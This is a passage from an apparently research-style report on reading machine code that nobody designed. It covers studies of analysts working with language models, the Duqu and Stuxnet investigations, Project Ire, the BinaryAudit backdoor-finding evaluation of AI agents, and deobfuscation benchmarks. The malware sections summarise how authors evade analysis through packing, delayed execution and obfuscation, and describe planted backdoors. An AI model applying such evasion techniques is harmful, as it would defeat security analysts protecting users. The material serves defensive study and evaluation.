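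The function is now twice as likely to do decompression as not. Analysts never write these odds down, but their judgement depends on a rough sense of how often each pattern occurs in each kind of code. They get that sense from years of reading programs that people wrote. Nobody has comparable experience with the output of program searches, and the frequencies there could be quite different.

Yona recommends thinking about a program as its author would have, in terms of C and its data structures, because the compiler adds a lot of detail that the author never considered. When there are several ways to do something, the analyst asks which one this programmer would have chosen. A participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues used the same idea to catch decompiler errors. If Hex-Rays showed him what looked like an infinite loop, he assumed that the decompiler was wrong, because "in programming,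 no one does anything all that odd". This assumption is much riskier for synthesized code, because a search will keep odd code if it passes the tests and makes the program shorter.

Yona describes a binary taken from a router, where the analyst may not know the operating system, the programming language or even the type of processor. The analyst can still look for byte patterns that match what any such program must do, such as repeat steps and move data in memory. Yona thinks there is always a way to start making sense of such code, because a person should be able to interpret any code that a computer can. This is a good argument that people can work out how the code operates, but a processor's ability to run a program is no evidence that anyone can recover its purpose.

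### Measuring what somebody has understood

An analyst looking for a program's licence check succeeds by finding it, even without understanding most of the program. This makes it hard to compare analysts or tools. Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) said in *Decomperson* that there was no existing measure of how well a reverse engineer understands a function. They noted that an expert may do a job with limited but focused understanding, while a novice may need to know far more about the same binary.

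They proposed using matching decompilation as the measure. A person shows understanding by writing source code, and the score is the overlap between its assembly code and the original's:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of assembly lines. A perfect match scores 1. In a 24-hour competition in 2020, more than 150 people submitted over 35,000 attempts at 23 binaries, and more than 300 efforts ended in a perfect match.

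Source code is more exact than a verbal description. Burk and colleagues point out that "this function averages a list of integers" doesn't specify what happens when the list is empty. But the score measures only mechanism, so the dungeon version of the fax decoder would get full marks.

To judge whether an analyst has correctly worked out what a program is for, the scorer must already know. Researchers can ensure this by writing the test program themselves, stripping it, and asking people to explain it, as the largest study of analysts working with language models did.

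### Forty-eight analysts and a language model

*Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, reports an experiment with 24 people who called themselves experts and 24 who called themselves novices. The experts averaged six years of experience and the novices two. Each person analysed one program with help from a language model and another without. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the models.

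The researchers wrote two programs with 26 functions each. The first, 427 lines long, is a server that exchanges encoded, compressed and encrypted messages with its users. An analyst has to find the administrator's name in the code, notice that an encryption key depends on the time and is therefore easy to guess, and work out which commands make the server reveal a secret file. The compression is run-length encoding, so the program contains code similar to the fax decoder.

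The second program has 461 lines and encrypts and stores users' files. A flaw in one command lets users read files in other people's folders, including a file with a fingerprint of the administrator's key. The program derives that key from only two bytes, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Participants had IDA Pro, a widely used reverse engineering tool that includes the Hex-Rays decompiler. When the model was enabled, they could ask it to summarise a function, name the function or its variables, recognise a standard algorithm, look for security flaws or explain a library call. They could also chat with the model freely. They couldn't use a debugger or run the programs, so they lacked the main way Votipka's participants tested their guesses.

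Afterwards, each participant wrote an explanation of how to obtain the secret. Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8, with one point for each of seven checkpoints and one for a completely correct solution. They agreed on 753 of the 768 points.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 8 | 4.79 | 3.12 |
| Average time per program, with or without help | 67 minutes | 70 minutes |
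| Change in rate of understanding with a model | Not significant | Up by about 98% |
| Names, types and comments recovered, without and with a model | 54 and 84 | 41 and 67 |

The paper gives 4.79 and 3.12 as the scores without help, but these match the averages of all sessions in its summary table, so they may include sessions in which people had help. The rate of understanding, which is a participant's score divided by the time taken in minutes, has a similar problem. The paper gives the unaided novices' rate as 0.06 in one place and 0.04 in another. Their rate with a model was 0.07, so 0.06 looks like an average over both conditions, and the reported 98 per cent gain fits 0.04.

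With a model's help, novices' rates were not significantly different from experts'. Experts gained little from the model. One called it "a hit or miss on usefulness", but said reading its summary took little effort and a correct one was very valuable.

The scoring may have made the novices' progress look broader than it was. Five of the 14 checkpoints across the two programs gave a point for mentioning a particular standard algorithm, which a model can often name in seconds. A novice could copy the name into the explanation and earn the point without understanding the code. The published averages don't separate these points from those for finding the flaws.

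The models were from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was the default, but participants could choose GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro instead. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and might help experts more.

### Known algorithms and custom code

The researchers' presentation of *Decompiling the Synergy* includes a function from the first program that shows how a model can help. Simplified, its pseudo-code is:

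```
v6 = -1640531527 * a1
repeat a1 times:
    v5 -= mix(v4) ^ (key[(v6 >> 11) & 3] + v6)
    v6 += 1640531527
    v4 -= mix(v5) ^ (key[v6 & 3] + v6)
```

Here `mix` stands for a few shifts and additions, `^` compares two numbers bit by bit, and `>>` shifts a number's bits to the right. The function's purpose would be very hard to work out from the arithmetic alone. But the constant is well known to cryptographers, and a model immediately identified the function as decrypting data with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. Someone could also have identified the algorithm by searching for the constant online, as seven of Votipka's participants did with unusual constants.

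The answer is slightly wrong, because the lines that choose part of the key with `(v6 >> 11) & 3` and `v6 & 3` belong to XTEA, a later revision of TEA. The researchers also call it TEA. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the program encrypts its messages, but a standard TEA program would decrypt those messages into nonsense.

One of Votipka's participants had a good way to catch this kind of mistake. He suspected that some malware used Blowfish encryption, so he downloaded a public version and ran both programs on a file of zeros. Matching output would support his guess, and different output would show that someone had modified the method.

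Experts with a model spent significantly less time on four functions, all of which contained standard algorithms, including the run-length code. They were roughly two to three times as fast, though the published figures vary. On two custom functions, experts with a model were at least 314 per cent slower on average, according to the paper, and they returned to the one that handled users' requests up to 14 more times.

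The researchers think that experts used the time they saved on standard algorithms to study the unfamiliar parts, so the model did not necessarily make custom code harder. The time saved and the extra time spent roughly cancelled out, and experts understood the whole program no faster. Their *Decompiling the Synergy* summary compares this with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

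The function names that people and models chose show a similar division. The researchers accepted any name with the right meaning, so `handle_connection` counted as correct for `handle_request`.

| | Correct names from models | Correct names from people |
|---|---|---|
| 13 functions with known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 other functions | 57% | 65% |

The paper reports the difference on known algorithms as significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, far above its own threshold of 0.05. A misprint for 0.04 would explain this. The difference on the other functions was not significant. Whatever the correct p-value is, the comparison on known algorithms is fairly weak because it includes only 13 of them.

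The models' fall from 85 to 57 per cent is still suggestive, because people did equally well on both kinds of function. It also fits the evidence from naming tools, which do much better on code that resembles their training data. A model could well recognise `f31` as `concatMap`, but 57 per cent is the better guide for an invented function with no familiar equivalent. Even that figure comes from functions written by people.

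### Names that people choose and names that a model supplies

Participants ended up with far more names, types and comments when they used a model. Recovering more of these by hand was associated with a higher score, but getting more of them from the model was not.

The researchers suggest that naming a function is part of understanding it. To replace `sub_401230` with `decode_row`, a person has to decide what the function does, and a ready-made name lets them skip that decision. This is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, since someone who understands more of a program can name more of it. Mantovani and colleagues found no significant link between renaming and performance, though the programs in their study were smaller.

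Participants combined the two most successfully when they asked for a summary and then named the function themselves. They did this 154 times, and those who did it more tended to have higher rates of understanding. A better test of the researchers' explanation would give one group good names in advance and make another group invent its own. If the second group understood more in the same amount of time, readers of an automatically labelled synthesized library would still have to do much of the work of understanding it.

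Participants who asked the model their questions early also seemed to do better. Eleven usually asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it, and nine of them were among the ten best performers with a model. The ten best asked an average of 1.7 questions per function, while the ten worst asked 3.4. Asking early may help, but people who understand a function quickly also have less reason to ask about it again.

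### False leads

The model wrongly suggested to three participants that the code contained a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its reserved memory, and all three reported it. They spent at least 231 per cent longer than average on the functions concerned, and according to the researchers' presentation, all three submitted a wrong solution early. Across all participants, those who made more requests to find security flaws tended to score lower.

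In their presentation, the researchers put these three at under 1 per cent of the models' responses, but the true error rate is almost certainly higher. They found the three in the participants' final explanations, so they would not have counted a false claim that a participant recognised and ignored. One expert mentioned that the model had reported a memory error that turned out not to exist.

Ten of the 48 explanations written with a model's help contained at least one misunderstanding, the same number as among the 48 written without it. The invented flaws, however, came only from people with a model.

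### What a million lines would cost

The experiment gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to understand a large program. The two programs average 444 lines, and experts spent 67 minutes on each, or about 400 lines an hour. If the time grew in proportion to length, one expert would need 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, for a million lines, and would still score only 60 per cent of the maximum, as the experts did with their 4.79.

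Other studies give similar or higher figures:

| Study and participants | Lines | Minutes | Lines per hour | Hours for a million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decompiling the Synergy*, experts with pseudo-code | 444 | 67 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Mantovani and colleagues, experts with assembly only | 353 | 92 | 230 | 4,300 |
| Mantovani and colleagues, novices with assembly only | 353 | 340 | 62 | 16,000 |

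Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about malware from fewer than 150 lines of decompiled code, a rate of at most 230 lines an hour.

None of these figures measures reading speed. The 461-line program includes a 107-line function that lists files, and participants could solve the problem without it. A participant who ignored it would still seem to have read all 461 lines.

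The assumption that effort grows in proportion to length is also doubtful. A more general formula is

$$T(n) = 67 \text{ minutes} \times \left(\frac{n}{444}\right)^k$$

where $n$ is the number of lines and $k$ describes how quickly effort grows. The estimate of 2,500 hours assumes that $k$ is 1. If $k$ is 1.2, a million lines take about 12,000 hours, and if it is 0.8, they take about 540. The experiment can't tell these apart, because its two programs are almost the same length. Length may be a poor guide in any case. Mantovani and colleagues found that the number of instructions was a very poor predictor of how long a piece of code takes to understand. Both experts and novices spent the most time on blocks that prepare the arguments for a function call. These are usually easy to read, but the reader has to think about what the values are.

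The work is likely to take longer than this for several reasons. In a program of 26 functions, a person can remember most of what they have found, but nobody can do this with 50,000 functions, and the meaning of one may depend on many others. A team can divide the work, but its members must then spend time sharing results. The participants also knew that there was a secret to find, and the researchers had designed both programs so that an expert could solve them in about an hour. About a quarter of the functions contained standard algorithms. The remaining 40 per cent of the points would also probably take longer to earn than the first 60, since people tend to get the easy ones first.

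Other factors would reduce the time needed. Large programs contain a lot of library code, which tools can often identify automatically. They also contain many similar functions, so someone who has understood one function that handles a request will understand the next twenty faster. A debugger would help, and so might newer models. Most importantly, analysts rarely need to understand a million lines. To find out whether a program checks its licence online, for example, the time needed depends on how quickly they can find the relevant few hundred lines, and a single pop-up message may lead straight to them.

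Most of these savings depend on how people write and build software. A synthesized program has no pop-up messages unless its task requires them, and tools that identify library code have nothing to match its invented functions against. If a system like DreamCoder has compressed the program, it may also contain less repetition than human code. Each line is then more likely to be new to the reader, so an analyst will probably read fewer than 400 lines an hour.

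## Malware analysis: judging purpose without reading everything

Malware analysts have too many files to read them all at 400 lines an hour. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* cites an estimate of 732,000 new malicious files a day. Even if each contained only 1,000 lines of its author's own code, experts would need about 1.8 million hours to read one day's files. Analysts therefore judge most files from evidence they can collect without reading the code, and read only the rest closely.

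### From a suspicious file to a verdict

The work usually goes through the steps below, though analysts often skip or repeat some of them.

| Step | What it takes in | What it yields | How malware authors evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The file's bytes | Its type, readable text and named system functions, and whether anyone has seen it before | Altering the file slightly, or packing it |
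| Isolated execution | A copy running on a sealed-off computer | The files it changes, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts | Making the program wait, or do nothing unless it is on a real target |
| Function matching | The instructions of each function | Names of known library functions, and links to earlier malware | Recompiling or rearranging the code |
| Capability rules | The calls, constants and text in each function | A list of things the code can do, and where | Hiding the calls and constants until the program runs |
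| Close reading | The remaining functions | An account of how they work and what they are probably for | Obfuscation and decoys |

Packing means compressing or encrypting a program and attaching a short routine that restores it in memory when it starts. Someone who looks only at the file sees little more than that routine.

Suppose a company's staff receive a program that supposedly displays scanned invoices and has 1,200 functions. During triage, an analyst computes a fingerprint of the file and finds no match in a database of known malware. The file's readable text includes "row too long" and an unfamiliar web address. On an isolated machine, the program displays an invoice, contacts the address ten minutes later, and copies itself into a folder whose programs run when the computer starts. Function matching then identifies 1,050 functions as ordinary library code, including a fax decoder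 from a public image viewer. Another 20 match a program that stole bank passwords the year before.

Capability rules cover some of the rest. A rule lists features that tend to occur together when code does a particular thing:

```
capability: replace files with encrypted copies
one function contains all of:
    a call that lists the files in a folder
    a call that writes to a file
    a constant from a known encryption method
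```

The open-source tool capa has hundreds of rules of this kind. They describe how code works, so a backup program could match this one as easily as ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment. An analyst has to read the matching functions, and some of their callers, to find out whose files the program encrypts and who holds the key. In this case, that might be 40 of 1,200 functions.

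Each step can miss something. A run on an isolated machine shows only what the program does there. Stuxnet's sabotage code, for example, does nothing unless the infected computer controls particular industrial equipment. Function matching can miss familiar code built with a different compiler. Analysts therefore look for agreement between steps. The invented invoice viewer looks hostile because it starts with the computer, which an invoice viewer has no need to do, and shares code with known data-stealing malware.

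### Duqu: an unknown language

Duqu was an espionage program that drew wide attention in 2011. Most of it was ordinary C++, but *The Mystery of the Duqu Framework*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes a large piece that matched no language the security company's analysts knew.

The analysts already understood a lot about this piece. It contacted the attackers' servers, fetched extra modules and ran them. They had identified 60 classes, which are templates for objects that combine data with functions, and could explain how the code waited for an event, such as the arrival of network data, and then called a function chosen in advance. But the details didn't fit C++. Each object carried its own table of functions, the table's position varied from class to class, and a function could receive the object's address in any register or on the stack. The analysts ruled out C++,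 Objective C, Java, Python, Ada, Lua and many other languages. After what they called "countless hours of analysis", they asked the public for help. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Solves Duqu Framework Mystery* dates the request to March 7, 2012.

Securelist's *The mystery of Duqu Framework solved* reports receiving more than 200 comments and 60 e-mails. Some people suggested Lisp, Erlang or Go. A commenter called igorsk pointed out that the code resembled the output of a framework for writing C in an object-oriented style. He was also "99% sure" that a Microsoft compiler had produced it because, like that compiler's usual output, it used the register `esi` first for temporary values and cleaned up the stack with the instruction `pop ecx`.

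Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky then wrote C code by hand and tried different compiler versions and settings until one function came out identical to Duqu's. This required Microsoft's 2008 compiler with two particular options, and even reordering the `if` and `else` blocks broke the match. He published the answer on March 19, according to International Business Times, 12 days after the appeal.

The analysts worked out what the component was for before they identified its language. Identifying the language told them more about the programmers. Kaspersky concluded that they were experienced "old-school" programmers who had probably reused code from an older project. The identical bytes are much stronger evidence for C and the compiler than for these conclusions about the programmers.

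Outsiders solved the puzzle by recognising the typical output of a compiler and a programming style that other people used. Machine code found directly by search might show neither, in which case asking the public would be much less likely to help.

### Stuxnet: an unknown machine

The analysts who studied Stuxnet knew the language and could read the code, but they didn't know what it was for. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and part of it altered the programs on industrial controllers, the small computers that operate factory equipment. The security company Symantec began analysing it on July 13, 2010.

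By September 2010, when it published *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec had extracted all the code that Stuxnet put on the controllers. The code set numbered addresses to particular values. Symantec explained that whether an address belonged to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt "cannot be seen from the code", and it asked for help from people who had programmed such controllers in several industries. The fax decoder and the dungeon map presented the same problem.

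Slides by O Murchu (2010), one of the Symantec analysts, describe a clue in the code that checked a controller's configuration. Stuxnet looked for a network card that used Profibus, a standard for connecting industrial devices, and then for more than 33 occurrences of the hexadecimal values 7050 and 9500. Symantec could describe this check exactly without knowing what equipment Stuxnet was looking for.

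Symantec released parts of the code in early November and again asked experts for help, the Dutch magazine Computable reported. Rob Hulsebos responded. The website that published his guest article *Stuxnet Lesson* identifies him as the "Dutch Profibus expert" in Symantec's account. The two values were ID numbers for types of Profibus device, both of them frequency converter drives, which control the speed of motors. One was from a company in Finland and the other from a company in Tehran.

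The rest of the code then made sense. According to Symantec, Stuxnet waited until the drives were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Over months, it changed the frequency for short intervals to 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,064, which would disrupt whatever the motors were driving. Few industrial processes need speeds as high as those Stuxnet waited for. The United States controls exports of certain drives that exceed 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. This Week in Security (2010) dates Symantec's announcement to November 12, four months after the work began.

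Symantec was too optimistic when it said it could describe the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code. The worm also contained a second, disabled attack, which Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* described in detail in February 2011. This attack was designed for six groups of 164 devices, and would sabotage 110 of the 164 for about seven minutes. Symantec still couldn't say definitely what the sabotage was meant to achieve. In 2013, Symantec reported on an older version of the worm with a different attack, which closed valves at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

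Hulsebos knew what 9500 meant because he worked with Profibus. The meaning was in an industry list of device numbers, and more time spent reading the instructions would probably not have revealed it. An analyst who didn't think to check that list could have understood every line of Stuxnet and still not known what it was for.

### Project Ire

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a system in 2025 that was meant to automate the whole process. Ordinary tools first identify the file's type, structure and interesting areas, and reconstruct its control-flow graph. A language model then chooses functions to examine, calls decompilers and other tools, and records its findings as a chain of evidence. Another tool checks the claims in the model's report against that evidence and against statements from human experts. Finally, the system classifies the file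 as malicious or benign.

Microsoft tested it on two sets of files. Precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that it flagged.

| | Windows drivers | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Known good and bad drivers from public sources | Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools couldn't classify |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
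| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Benign files wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

The system missed about three-quarters of the malware among the hard cases. Files were in this set because other tools had failed on them, so a lower score is unsurprising. The system may also have done better on the drivers because the malicious ones came from a public database and the model's training data could have included information about them, while the hard files were all newer than that data.

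A precision of 0.89 sounds good enough for everyday use, but it depends on how common malware is. If a share $p$ of files is malicious, recall is $r$, and the system flags a share $f$ of benign files, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Going by Microsoft's figures, about 55 per cent of the hard cases were malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to 0.0065, meaning that more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. The system is therefore much more useful as a second opinion on suspicious files than as a filter for all files.

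The reports Microsoft published show the evidence behind the verdicts. One program contained the names of antivirus programs, such as `avp.exe`, and a function that shut down any program with a matching name. This is strong evidence, and most of it comes from readable text in the program. The system also suggested that another function might be trying to defeat debuggers, because it checked a value and then triggered two unusual processor interrupts. The checking tool marked this claim as unsupported, and Microsoft says the claim was wrong. On Windows, one of those interrupts is a normal way for a program to stop itself after detecting damage to its memory, so the function was probably a routine safety check.

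### Looking where an attacker would look

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a test of whether models can find backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. The researchers added backdoors to four open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave agents the binaries along with Ghidra and other free tools. To pass most of the tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor.

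The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of the backdoors. On clean programs, the models reported a problem 28 per cent of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector should raise such false alarms less than 0.001 per cent of the time.

One success shows how little code a model may need to read. The researchers had changed a web server so that it would run any command sent in a secret header, a labelled line at the start of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library used and found `popen`, which runs commands. Only one function called `popen`, so the model decompiled that function and identified the backdoor within five minutes.

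The function was named `li_check_debug_header`, and the model's output described a "debug header" function calling `popen` as a classic sign of a backdoor. The binaries were supposed to have no debugging symbols, but this name had evidently survived in a library. It helped the model, and a real attacker would probably have removed it.

Another success may have been luck. A Hacker News commenter called comex reran a task involving Dropbear, a program for logging in to other computers. Before looking at the binary, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would check the password functions because attackers often target them. The first function it examined was the password function, which contained the backdoor. When the researchers put a backdoor in a different Dropbear function, no agent found it.

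In the published runs of the password task, Claude named the right function two times out of three. It also reported a backdoor in both runs on a clean version of the program. The scoring checks only the location, so a model that always names the password function could pass without understanding the change. Still, looking there first is sensible, and a human expert might well do the same, because people who write backdoors want to get past passwords.

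Expectations can also make a model ignore good evidence. The researchers added seven lines to `dnsmasq`, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run commands contained in incoming messages. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it started a command shell. But `dnsmasq` has a legitimate feature that runs scripts, and the model assumed it was looking at that feature without checking where the command came from.

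The scores also depend on how long the models are allowed to think. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for BinaryAudit, lists GPT-5.2-Codex at 9 per cent with its ordinary settings and 46 per cent at its highest effort, with no false alarms at the higher setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent but wrongly flagged 17 per cent of clean programs. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

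None of the backdoors used serious obfuscation. One commenter on Hacker News predicted that hiding the system functions and text would reduce the success rate to zero, and another replied that hiding system functions is itself suspicious. Both may be partly right, since an analyst can learn from the concealment where to look but not what is hidden there.

### Obfuscated code

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested whether language models can undo obfuscation. Its benchmark, BinDeObfBench, applies six kinds of obfuscation to 2,092 C and C++ programs, in all 63 possible combinations. One kind adds branches that never run, and another replaces simple arithmetic with long equivalent formulas. The benchmark compiles each combination for four processors at four optimization levels. The models received decompiled functions from a sample of these programs and tried to make them readable.

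Pseudo-code often doesn't compile, so the researchers couldn't run the results. They instead measured how closely each result resembled the pseudo-code of the original program before obfuscation:

$$S = 0.55\,S_{\text{meaning}} + 0.45\,S_{\text{features}}$$

The first part of the score compares lists of numbers that a small language model produces to represent each version's meaning. The second measures how much their inputs, global variables, function calls and return values overlap. The score can miss serious mistakes. If a model restored the fax decoder but declared a run's length as `char`, nearly everything the formula compares would still match.

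A small model trained for this job scored 78 per cent on programs with one kind of obfuscation. On programs with all six kinds, it scored 58 per cent, below the 63 per cent scored by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. This suggests that training on known kinds of obfuscation helps most when each kind appears alone.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 made obfuscated pseudo-code much simpler but no closer in meaning to the original, by the score used. A measure of reading effort fell by two-thirds, from 257,400 to 85,600. The score for closeness in meaning was 72 per cent before any model had worked on the code and 70 per cent for DeepSeek-R1's version.

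The researchers also obfuscated 500 functions from real malware. DeepSeek-R1 reduced the reading effort by about 60 per cent but had trouble preserving the meaning of complicated arithmetic. The specially trained model preserved that meaning best. All the models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026.

### What frontier models can do with whole programs

SRE-Bench, the test in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, is a better guide to current models. Its developers, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs of about 17,000 lines each. They compiled these into 262 binaries, half of them with strong protection against analysis. Each binary has six tasks, such as decoding a private file format or driving a client through an unknown network protocol.

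The table covers five of the eight models in the public test, where the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work applied. Its averages exclude runs that produced nothing to grade, mostly because the model refused or reached its text limit.

| Model | Binaries graded, of 262 | Average score, of 6 | Score on malware, of 6 | Cost per binary | Minutes per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 5.72 | $13.50 | 18 |
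| GPT-5.6-Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 2.06 | $42.50 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 0.19 | $34.70 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 0.34 | $23.60 | 81 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0.00 | $26.60 | 149 |

GPT-6-Astra took an average of 18 minutes per binary. A human expert reading 400 lines an hour would need about 42 hours to cover 17,000 lines, though neither the model nor the expert would have to read every line to complete the tasks. The 18-minute average also excludes all the games, in which agents had to find hidden behaviours, because none of GPT-6-Astra's runs on them could be graded. Games were its weakest category when OpenAI ran it without restrictions.

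In those runs, which had no spending limit, GPT-6-Astra completed all six tasks in 88 per cent of attempts. Given four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 99 per cent of the binaries. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 82 and 98 per cent. But GPT-6-Astra gave both correct and incorrect answers for 69 of the 262 binaries, and the test didn't measure whether it could tell which were correct. This matters because an analyst with an unknown file has no grader to check the answers.

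Protection still works against most models. On otherwise identical builds, it reduced Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, but GPT-6-Astra's fell by only 0.10. At the start of 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that language models had put an end to obfuscation. *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* (Quarkslab, 2026) calls the customer "not right, but not entirely wrong", which fits these results.

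The malware tasks asked agents to write a tool that removes the effects of a safe imitation of malware without damaging innocent files. Agents therefore knew from the start that the program was hostile and had to find out how it worked, whereas Project Ire has to decide whether a file is malicious. Knowing what counted as a proper clean-up also mattered, and one extra sentence of explanation raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate across the whole benchmark from 76 to 82 per cent.

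Another experiment shows how much familiar code helps. The researchers set the same kind of compression task with three programs, each compiled in eight ways:

| Program | GPT-5.6-Sol solved | GPT-5.5 solved | Average cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program of about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Public compressor with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
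| New, full-sized program | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

Analysing the modified public compressor cost about a tenth as much as analysing the full-sized new one. The new program may also have been more complicated, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. The small program shows that unfamiliar code can be easy to analyse if it is short. The largest programs in the benchmark have fewer than 30,000 lines, and nobody has shown that the best models would do as well on a million lines.

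### Which clues a synthesized program would offer

Most verdicts in these cases rest on system calls, surviving text, reused code, and knowledge of what attackers want. A synthesized program would offer only some of these clues.

The generated code's calls to the outside world would be easier to see than malware's, because it can affect the world only through functions that people put in the starting library. The library for the run-length decoder has no function that opens a file or a network connection, so a reader can be sure without reading `f31` that the decoder does neither. If someone added a function called `send`, a simple search would find every invented function that uses it, directly or through others. A program could hide such a call only if the library let it build new code or commands while running, and the designers could leave out that ability.

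Text would usually be scarce, as it is in the synthesized decoder. Function matching would still find familiar functions that the search had rediscovered, such as `concatMap` in `f31`. It could also compare the libraries from two runs of the same system, ignoring the numbers. But these matches would probably cover a much smaller share of the program than the 1,050 library functions do in the invoice viewer.

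Motives would help least with machine-generated code. Malware analysts look at password checks because attackers want to get in, and at code that encrypts files because attackers want money. A reader could expect synthesized code to help the program fit its examples or raise its score, but that applies equally to every function, so it doesn't help the reader choose which one to open first.

A malware author hides what the code is for, but a search process doesn't normally reward concealment. SRE-Bench's protections replace readable text with misleading text, and can substitute a different program when they detect an analyst. Someone reading a synthesized program rarely has to worry about planted false clues. However, a search that rewards programs for escaping detection could produce concealment that nobody wrote.

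Even code that isn't meant to deceive can have an unclear purpose. Suppose a search produced a controller program that sets an address to 1,410 under certain conditions. A reader could see the instruction but would still have to find out what equipment was connected to that address, as Symantec did.

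## Reading programs that no one designed

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have been trying to explain code that nobody wrote. They have mostly studied small examples, and they had one advantage over Symantec's analysts, who didn't know what equipment Stuxnet controlled. The researchers knew exactly what conditions had produced the code and could run it again under any others.

### Programs that copy themselves

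*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short machine-code programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It has 80 instructions and only copies itself. The simulator occasionally flips a random bit, and when memory fills up, it removes old programs and those that cause many errors. Nobody sets the programs a task, but variants that copy themselves more often become more common.

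Programs in Tierra locate code by patterns of 0s and 1s instead of numbered addresses. In Ray's original program, the pattern 1111 marks the beginning, 1110 marks the end, and 1100 marks the copying routine. The program finds its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, and copies that many instructions.

A 45-instruction parasite soon evolved, and Ray worked out how:

1. One flipped bit changed the copying routine's marker from 1100 to 1110.
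2. The program took this for its end marker and calculated its length as 45 instead of 80.
3. It copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine.
4. When the offspring looked for the pattern 1100, it found one in a neighbouring program. Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so the neighbour's routine copied the parasite.

Ray checked this explanation by growing the parasite alone, where it couldn't reproduce, and next to the original program, where it could.

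He also explained a program that exploits parasites. It differs from the original by 19 instructions, but two changes in how it runs account for its success. Its copying routine never returns control to the parasite that called it. It then replaces the parasite's stored location and length with its own, so the parasite's processor copies this program from then on. In another run, programs evolved without an end marker. They found their length by measuring the distance from their beginning to a marker in the middle and doubling it. A human programmer would be unlikely to write this, but it is easy to follow once someone has pointed it out.

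Other results were harder to explain. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite later overcame their resistance. It differed from the shorter parasite in one place, where seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced a single one. Ray tested it against a resistant program and found that the two could coexist, while 14 other parasites of the same length failed. He concluded only that it had evolved "some way to circumvent the immunity". He also hadn't worked out how parasites rearranged pieces of other programs' code.

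Ray's system, Tierra, saved more than 29,000 different self-copying programs, and he explained a handful of them in detail, none longer than 80 instructions. He could compare these with the original program, which he had written and commented himself, and many of its markers kept their meaning in its descendants. That is more like studying a patch to a familiar program than reading an unfamiliar one. Tierra therefore shows that people can explain small changes that nobody designed, but it is weaker evidence that they can explain whole programs of this kind.

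### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson started from random designs instead. He used a chip whose wiring depends on bits in its memory. Each design's 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of a 10-by-10 square of cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, although each cell responds within a few nanoseconds.

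An evolutionary search loaded each design onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone, and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in \text{1 kHz}} v_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in \text{10 kHz}} v_t\,\right|$$

where $v_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are nearly equal constants. The search ran for two to three weeks and 5,000 generations of 50 designs each. By the end, the output was steadily low for one tone and steadily high for the other.

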